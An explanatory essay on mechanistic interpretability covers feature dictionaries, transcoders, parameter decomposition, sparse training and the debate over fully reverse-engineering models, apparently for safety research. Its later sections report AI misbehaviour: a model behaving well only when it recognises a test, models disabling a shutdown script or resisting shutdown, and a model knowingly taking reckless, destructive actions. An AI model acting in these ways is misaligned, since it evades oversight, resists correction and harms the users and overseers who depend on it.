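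Small errors with no known structure blocked shorter proofs. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is very simple, with a main component about 620 times as large as the next. Working out that product takes a lot of computation, so Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately. They then had to assume the four small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They also couldn't find a much shorter way to check the part of the network that copies.

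Interference poses the same problem. It usually cancels in part, but a proof that doesn't track the signs of the overlaps has to allow for the worst case, in which all the interference adds up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If they are right, a person could understand the main mechanism and still be unable to give a short guarantee about the whole network.

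Later work uses proofs to choose between explanations. Researchers had disagreed about how small networks learn certain algebraic operations, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposes a new explanation that gives shorter proofs and tighter guarantees than the earlier ones.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends the method to learned feature dictionaries. A crosscoder is a dictionary with one shared list of features for several layers. The proof follows the features from layer to layer and bounds the error as

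$$\text{error}_l \le K_l \cdot \text{error}_{l-1} + \text{new error in layer } l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can magnify a difference in its input. If $K_l$ were 2 everywhere, an error from the first layer could count 512 times by the tenth. Current crosscoders give no useful guarantee for a whole model, although the proof does give one for a single MLP layer.

The new error includes the interactions between features. The researchers measured these by finding the feature that contributed most to each neuron and treating the contributions of all the others as error. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, the largest contribution averaged only 30 per cent of the total, so most neurons responded to a mixture of features. A penalty on the other contributions raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

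In the model's middle layer, the penalised crosscoder kept 63 per cent of the performance it had recovered when only the largest feature at each neuron was retained, while an ordinary crosscoder kept 10 per cent. The trade-off was similar in models that differed a thousandfold in size. This suggests that some interactions come from the choice of dictionary, and that a better one can remove them. But even with every feature retained, the crosscoders recovered only 13 per cent of the performance of the last layer.

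### Replacing layers with transcoders

A transcoder deals with shared neurons by replacing them. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe it as a wide, sparsely active layer that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input:

$$\mathrm{TC}(h) = W_{\text{dec}}\, \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \mathrm{MLP}(h)$$

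Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but reproduces its own input.

Each transcoder feature has its own nonlinearity, which makes its inputs easy to separate. The residual stream adds up what all the earlier layers write. If we ignore normalisation, feature $i$ in an earlier transcoder therefore contributes

$$f_i \,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

directly to the input of feature $j$ in a later one, where $f_i$ is its activity. If $f_i$ is 3 and the connection has a strength of 0.5, the contribution is 1.5, whatever the other features are doing.

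An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are active features, and its edges show how much each feature influenced later ones. Because few features are active, the graph covers a tiny part of the full table of connections. With 100 active features in each of two layers, there are at most 10,000 connections between them, and pruning the weak ones makes the graph smaller.

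The graph describes the replacement, which may compute its output differently from the original MLP. Researchers can patch a transcoder to agree with the network on one input, but Ladner and Althoff object that such patches partly defeat the aim of reproducing the mechanism. They also compared the 20 most active transcoder features in four language models before and after rewording a sentence. Their scores, averaged over layers, correspond to roughly 15 to 18 shared features after one word was replaced with a synonym, and 9 to 14 after a full rephrasing.

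Some of these changes may come from the model itself. GPT-2, for example, changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the single-word swaps. Ladner and Althoff therefore also compared each transcoder's output directly with that of the MLP it replaced, and looked for the largest difference over a range of altered inputs. In GPT-2 this difference grew in later layers, and it was generally larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders. An attribution graph can therefore look clear even when the transcoders behind it approximate the network poorly.

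Ordinary transcoders also leave the attention layers unchanged. A graph can include the information that attention carries from one word to another, but explaining why the model attended to that word requires another method.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and divides its weights into parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, which they call subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

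$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$, so we can understand it as a rule such as "if the text has an open bracket, prepare to close it". A matrix may have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the pieces can act on features in superposition.

Any matrix can be divided into pieces in countless ways. To choose one, Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces so that as few as possible matter for each token. A second network estimates which pieces matter. During training, the researchers remove the others, wholly or in part, and check that the predictions stay the same. They try random combinations of removals and also search for the combination that changes the predictions most.

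A test that only removes all the unimportant pieces at once would be too easy to pass. A lookup table could pass it by having a separate piece for each training text that reproduces the network's output for that text and nothing else. Such an explanation would be as long as the training data. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that any combination of the unimportant pieces can be kept or removed. The lookup table would fail this test because the pieces for other texts would interfere when kept.

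*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) applied the method's predecessor to toy models with 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10 dimensions, and recovered pieces that closely matched the true feature directions.

Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in the text. Someone who spent a minute on each piece could read all 9,972 in about a month of full-time work.

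The list of pieces may contain more numbers than the matrices it describes. Each piece takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so the full list contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the matrices contain about 28 million. The gain comes from replacing thousands of numbers with one readable rule, and it depends on how accurate those rules are.

Using only the pieces that mattered at each position raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training, so a substantial part of what it learned is missing. The pieces also failed the hardest version of the test. A 20-step search for a damaging combination changed the predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure (KL divergence), but a 320-step search changed them by 40.2, so some supposedly unimportant pieces clearly matter together.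 Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches is desirable, because a long enough search can exploit harmless interference, but they expect better decompositions to resist much more.

A case study illustrates how this requirement affects the length of an explanation. After an opening angle bracket and the letter u, the model predicts a closing bracket. The graph for this prediction had to withstand damaging removals and contained 162 pieces. For a later prediction of the same bracket, after a comma and the letter v, a milder test left a graph of only 14 pieces. This smaller graph gave the right answer under the milder test but failed completely under the harder one. The two graphs explain different predictions, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but the second shows that a short graph can omit much of the computation.

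Knowing what a piece does also lets researchers edit it. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write direction of one piece that responds to the start of an emoticon, and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They chose a case that was likely to work, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than this edit.

An explanation of how the pieces interact inside the MLPs is still missing. An attribution graph records how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular input, but the graph alone isn't enough to calculate the output. In a preliminary check, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how often pairs of pieces made large contributions to the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs had little overlap, but a few pieces overlapped with nearly all the others, and one of the four MLP layers had especially many interactions. The check doesn't show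 how much these interactions affect the model's predictions.

### Training with few weights

Researchers can also limit the number of connections by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero during training. A zero weight needs no explanation, because it means that two neurons have no direct connection. This constraint also discourages superposition, because reading a feature spread over 1,000 neurons takes 1,000 nonzero weights, while reading a feature that has its own neuron takes only one.

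*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* compares sparse networks with ordinary ones that predict text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of each network as they could while leaving it able to do the task. The circuits that remained were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse networks. Removing only those circuits severely damaged performance, so the networks did rely on them. Achieving greater accuracy took more connections.

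Small circuits are more useful if their weights can also be understood individually. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether they can be in sparse transformers trained on computer code and simple stories, and compares these with ordinary transformers. It finds that a substantial fraction of the sparse transformers' nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary ones. This result comes closest to Olah's hope of reading a network one weight at a time.

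The approach explains a specially trained network, and forcing weights to zero makes that network less capable. In the 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers, researchers connect the approach to existing models by training a sparse network together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary network. A bridge can show that the two networks hold corresponding information at some layer, but this doesn't guarantee that the ordinary network computes that information through the same small circuit.

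### How the total grows

Sparse training gives the strongest reason to expect the total number of connections to grow linearly with the number of features. If each neuron keeps at most 20 incoming weights, a network has at most 20 times as many connections as neurons, and this holds for every input. The limit applies to features only to the extent that neurons and features match. The smaller circuits and readable weights suggest that they often do, at least on the tasks tested.

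The evidence for parameter decomposition is a count from one small model. Its 9,972 pieces are few enough to list, but they form about 50 million pairs, so an explanation of how they work together stays short only if most pairs can be ignored. The finding that 205 pieces matter at a time makes this plausible. To learn how the total number of pieces grows with model size, researchers would need counts from models of several sizes.

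With transcoders, the number of features is linear by design and the graph for one prompt can be small, but neither fact limits the total number of connections across all prompts. That total depends on how much the network reuses connections from one prompt to another. Suppose a thousand prompts each give a graph with 100 connections. The combined explanation has 100 connections if every prompt uses the same ones, and 100,000 if no two prompts share any.

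Parameter decomposition faces the same problem when researchers combine explanations of separate predictions. If one set of pieces explains the network's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second, using both sets together should still reproduce the output on each text. The requirement that researchers can keep or remove unimportant pieces in any combination is meant to ensure this. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition meets this requirement well enough for researchers to build an account of the whole model.

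## What a complete list would allow, and whether it is short enough to use

Researchers can explain a single prediction without explaining the whole network. Those who want to explain all of it hope to make claims about everything a model could do. In his recorded talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah says he most wants safety research to be able to claim that a model will never deliberately do X, whatever situation it is in.

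### Claims about every input

Testing can't show that a model will never fail. If a model passes a million tests drawn at random from the inputs it will receive, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million. A service that answers a billion requests a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. If users later send inputs unlike the tests, that limit no longer holds. Olah (2023) points out in *Interpretability Dreams* that machine learning normally deals with average results over a given range of inputs, while the worry here is about the worst case outside that range.

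Elhage and colleagues suggest going through the features instead of the inputs. If every state is a combination of listed features, facts about the features can settle a question about all the states. Take the objects with six attributes of ten values each, and suppose a neuron in the next layer starts some unwanted action when its input exceeds 10. The constant is 2.0, the effects add up, and no value of any attribute adds more than 1.2. The largest possible input is then

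$$2.0 + 6 \times 1.2 = 9.2$$

so none of the million objects can start the action. The calculation needs only the constant and 60 effects, and it covers combinations that nobody has ever tested.

Now suppose the researcher's list leaves out an eleventh colour, which adds 2.5. An object with this colour and the strongest value of every other attribute gives 2.0 + 5 × 1.2 + 2.5 = 10.5, so one missing entry out of 61 makes the claim false. An interaction she didn't know about could do the same. Her findings about the listed colours, such as that red adds 0.8, are still correct.

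Proponents treat a linear list as critical to this goal, not just convenient, because nobody could check the states one by one. Elhage and colleagues describe a complete list as a "universal quantifier", the logician's term for "for all", over the basic units of a network's computation. They think it would be a significant step towards showing that certain circuits don't exist. Going through the whole list might also reveal a dangerous feature that nobody had thought to look for. A probe can't do this, because a researcher has to choose a concept before training one.

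### Representing deception is not deceiving

A complete list of features could support a claim about a model's safety. Elhage and colleagues suggest the claim that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in circuits X, Y and Z. They say it isn't quite right to claim that the model has no such feature at all, because a model that has to represent the world will also represent bad behaviour. It needs some representation of deception to follow a detective story or to warn a user about a fraudulent email.

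To show that a model can't lie, a researcher with a complete list of features would still have to know which features concern deception and which circuits would produce a lie, and then show that no route leads from those features to those circuits. If 10,000 features concerned deception and a lie-producing circuit had 50 features, there would be 500,000 direct connections to check, as well as indirect routes through other layers. A computer could do this quickly, but the researcher would also have to show that the many weak connections caused by superposition can't combine to produce a lie. The check would also miss any deception that relied on knowledge the model doesn't store as a feature.

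Olah also says it is very unclear how anyone would capture the meaning of "deliberately," and he calls the whole idea vague and highly speculative.

An explanation that works only on a narrow set of inputs wouldn't support a claim about safety, even if it were perfect on those inputs. Elhage and colleagues warn that such a claim has to hold on the full range of inputs and beyond it. Toy models often give perpendicular directions to features that occur together, so a researcher who studied texts on one subject might find a tidy set of directions and no sign of superposition. For example, a layer might store "acid" and "fraud" as opposite directions along one line. Someone who read only chemistry texts would label the line "acid", which would fit every text she had seen but miss "fraud".

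Explaining each kind of text separately may not solve this, because the explanations might not combine into one. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether researchers could end up with a good explanation for every small region of the data but none for the data as a whole.

### What an incomplete list can still do

Many useful claims don't depend on the features that are missing:

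| Claim | Can a missing feature make it false? |
|---|---|
| Feature A is active on this input | Only by overlapping with A and causing a false reading |
| Strengthening A had this effect in our tests | No |
| Only A and B contributed to this answer | Yes |
| No feature for deception takes part in circuit X | Yes |

Elhage and colleagues point out that a monitor could give false readings if it compared a model's activations with those from known examples of deception, because unrelated features can point partly in the same direction.

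Researchers can do a lot with a single direction. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and that sparse autoencoders did no better. It adds that the direction might also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour directly, but describes this as unlikely here.

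The intervention exposed a problem that ordinary tests had missed, and it needed no list of features. But it only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. To determine how the model behaves when it is completely unaware of being tested, researchers would need to know every way it represents being tested.

The features missing from a list are also unlikely to be a random sample. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet tended to lack rare concepts, and Olah worries that a feature that is hardly ever active could make the model behave completely differently when it is. A list with 99.9 per cent of a million features would still lack a thousand, probably including many of the rarest.

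*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between researchers, includes a rough argument for setting the standard this high. One participant scores an explanation by how much of a model's ability to predict text it reproduces, with simple word statistics as the zero point. By this estimate, an explanation that reproduced less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance would predict text no better than the older GPT-3.5. An explanation that reproduced 90 per cent could therefore leave out everything that made GPT-4 more worrying than earlier models.

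Another participant replies that the difference between the two models probably lies in a few crucial places, and doubts that anyone needs to explain 99 per cent. This helps a researcher who knows which places to study. A complete list is meant for cases where nobody knows, and the same participant is fairly pessimistic about that project, saying it would need "a 99.9% style bar".

### Too many features to read

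Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic, the company he runs, found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. This figure seems to include dead entries, since Templeton and colleagues counted about 12 million working features in their largest dictionary. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Examining just the 12 million for a minute each would take one person about 100 years of full-time work.

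Olah asks what happens if there are too many features to understand. He suggests that the features may be organised, so that researchers could use this structure to understand the features, much as they use features to understand the network. People can understand a large database, despite its many entries, because it has a structure. The simplest structure he describes is a feature family, a group of similar features that differ in some variable, such as orientation or size.

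The curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1 form such a family, with each detector responding to curves at one orientation. The weights between them follow a pattern as well. Early curve detectors excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. Suppose two layers each had 24 detectors, evenly spaced around the circle. There would be 576 weights between them, but if each weight depended only on the angle between the two detectors, then

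$$w_{ji} = g(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

and 24 numbers would describe them all.

Language models may have families too. Olah mentions neurons that seem to respond to a particular token in a particular language. With 50,000 tokens and 100 languages, a full family would have five million members, but a reader could understand it from 50,100 entries, one per token and one per language, and a rule for combining them. Describing a network by its features instead of its states shortens the description in the same way.

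Researchers would have to find these families among millions of features, and the network's weights might help. Some image networks have separate branches, and similar neurons tend to gather in the same branch. Olah reports that networks without branches have much the same grouping, which shows up when researchers analyse the weights between layers. The grouping is less clear in later layers, and researchers don't see it in language models. He thinks superposition hides it, because a network does best to overlap unrelated features. He expects the grouping to reappear once researchers can separate the features.

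If he is right, a list of a billion features might be manageable. But the evidence comes mostly from the early layers of image classifiers, where there is little superposition. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is less hopeful about language models. It thinks they have some readable structure that accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, plus a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Those rules might not belong to any family.

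Exceptions matter especially for claims about safety. If one member of a family of five million has an unusual connection, a claim about the whole family can be false. Verifying the claim therefore requires checking every member, which a computer could do by comparing the weights with the formula and reporting only the exceptions. People would then read the rules and the exceptions, so the approach would be practical only if that list were short enough. Nobody knows how long it would be for a large language model.

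Researchers could also reuse their work on one model to understand others if the same features appear in each. Olah calls this recurrence of features universality and thinks it holds to some extent, since many image networks contain the same kinds of detectors.

### Letting AI read the list

An AI system can also examine features and describe them in words, a method Anthropic already uses, as Amodei explains. If a thousand copies of a model each described one feature per second, they would describe a billion features in less than twelve days.

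Korznikov and colleagues also obtained good descriptions for entries with nearly random directions, so good descriptions wouldn't show that the list is right. Automation makes a long list easier to read, but researchers still need another way to find the correct features and show that none are missing.

Olah also worries about whether people should trust the model that writes the descriptions. If it mislabels a single dangerous feature out of a million, a person who checks a thousand labels at random has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the false one. There may be ways round this, but Olah expects many of them to make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. Two methods that each miss 10 per cent of problems independently would together miss only 1 per cent, but they would still miss 10 per cent if they relied on the same untrustworthy model and missed the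 same problems.

He would prefer people to do the analysis themselves if possible, and admits this is partly a matter of taste. He compares automated interpretability to the four colour theorem, which computers have proved in a way people can't follow. But he accepts that AI may be necessary, and he likes the idea of a compromise in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts.

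### The dispute over full reverse engineering

In *Charbel-Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, Charbel calls the idea of enumerating every type of feature "very poorly specified". The description is fair as long as researchers disagree about what a feature is and have no test for whether a list is complete. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that auditing a model for deception is out of reach, and questions how reverse engineering an arbitrary circuit in GPT-2 would help anyone detect it. The GPT-2 objection applies to studying scattered parts of a network, which enumeration is meant to improve on.

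Other sceptics expect faithful explanations to become more complex as models do, until they are too complex to be useful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that biologists aren't discouraged by the complexity of living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a good reason to expect progress but a weaker reason to expect a complete list, because biologists do useful work without a complete account of any animal.

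In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse engineering models. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He doesn't see a realistic way for interpretability to give the robust guarantees some people want from it, though he thinks the field has already produced things useful for safety.

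The team gives several reasons. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment understates what the removed part did. Models now also work over many steps and use outside tools, which makes their algorithms more complicated. The part of the activations that feature dictionaries fail to reproduce shows no sign of disappearing. Researchers find new concepts in it when they use larger dictionaries, which suggests to the team that the error isn't just interference between features already on the list.

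The team also tested whether classifiers built from a few dictionary entries would cope better with unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers. It had predicted that they would, but they mostly did not. The team still values dictionaries for finding things that nobody was looking for. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends starting with simpler methods and judging them by their results on concrete tasks.

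One of its own investigations studied Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour without looking inside the model. While solving maths problems, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. But researchers at another organisation later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally still resisted when given the same instruction, so the result for Gemini doesn't generalise to all models.

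*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply from December 2025, defends the goal of full understanding. Its author works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. The post compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which takes many experiments and can give a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows a programmer how many of her assumptions were wrong. The post also argues that future AI will probably be very different from current models, and that researchers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

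As evidence of progress, the post compares explanations of two behaviours of roughly similar complexity. A circuit that researchers described in 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. In a network trained to have few connections, about half a dozen channels and neurons were enough. The post acknowledges that neurons picked at random from the sparse network are much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits, and that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of interpretability its author can think of. It also acknowledges that full understanding might not be possible.

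A commenter on the post objects that being certain why a model did even one thing requires a complete account, because a person has to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model would change the answer. If the author settled for strong evidence instead, the commenter would see little difference from the pragmatic approach.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their posts suggest. Google DeepMind calls full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want work on it to stop. Which approach to choose depends largely on the claim one wants to make. The pragmatic case is strong for finding and correcting particular faults, since partial knowledge has already helped. But the pragmatic approach offers no route to a claim about every input, and the ambitious programme hasn't yet delivered such a claim. Even Amodei, who wants something like an MRI scan for AI, set Anthropic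 the goal of reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027, and an incomplete list might be enough for that.

### Feature lists in the audits of 2026

Developers publish a report called a system card with each major model, and Anthropic's cards describe how the company uses interpretability in safety audits. The interpretability section of the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers how the model's internal representations changed during training and what happened when researchers suppressed its representations of being tested.

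Anthropic says it "experimented with interpretability methods" as practical tools for investigating the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It names sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These were part of a wider alignment assessment that also included investigations of sabotage and of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task.

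The audit of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 used a feature dictionary too. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods by an outside writer, researchers trained the dictionary on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. They used gradients to estimate which features had most influenced the model's behaviour. The feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

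A dictionary like this can help explain something the model has done, but it can't support a claim about all the model's features. It covers only one layer, and because the researchers trained it on a snapshot of the model, it might lack features that changed afterwards.

In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive as it takes them. Testers who saw only the actions might have attributed them to a misunderstanding. The researchers didn't need a complete list of features for this finding, because they were analysing behaviour they had already observed, but they would need one to rule out such behaviour in untested situations.
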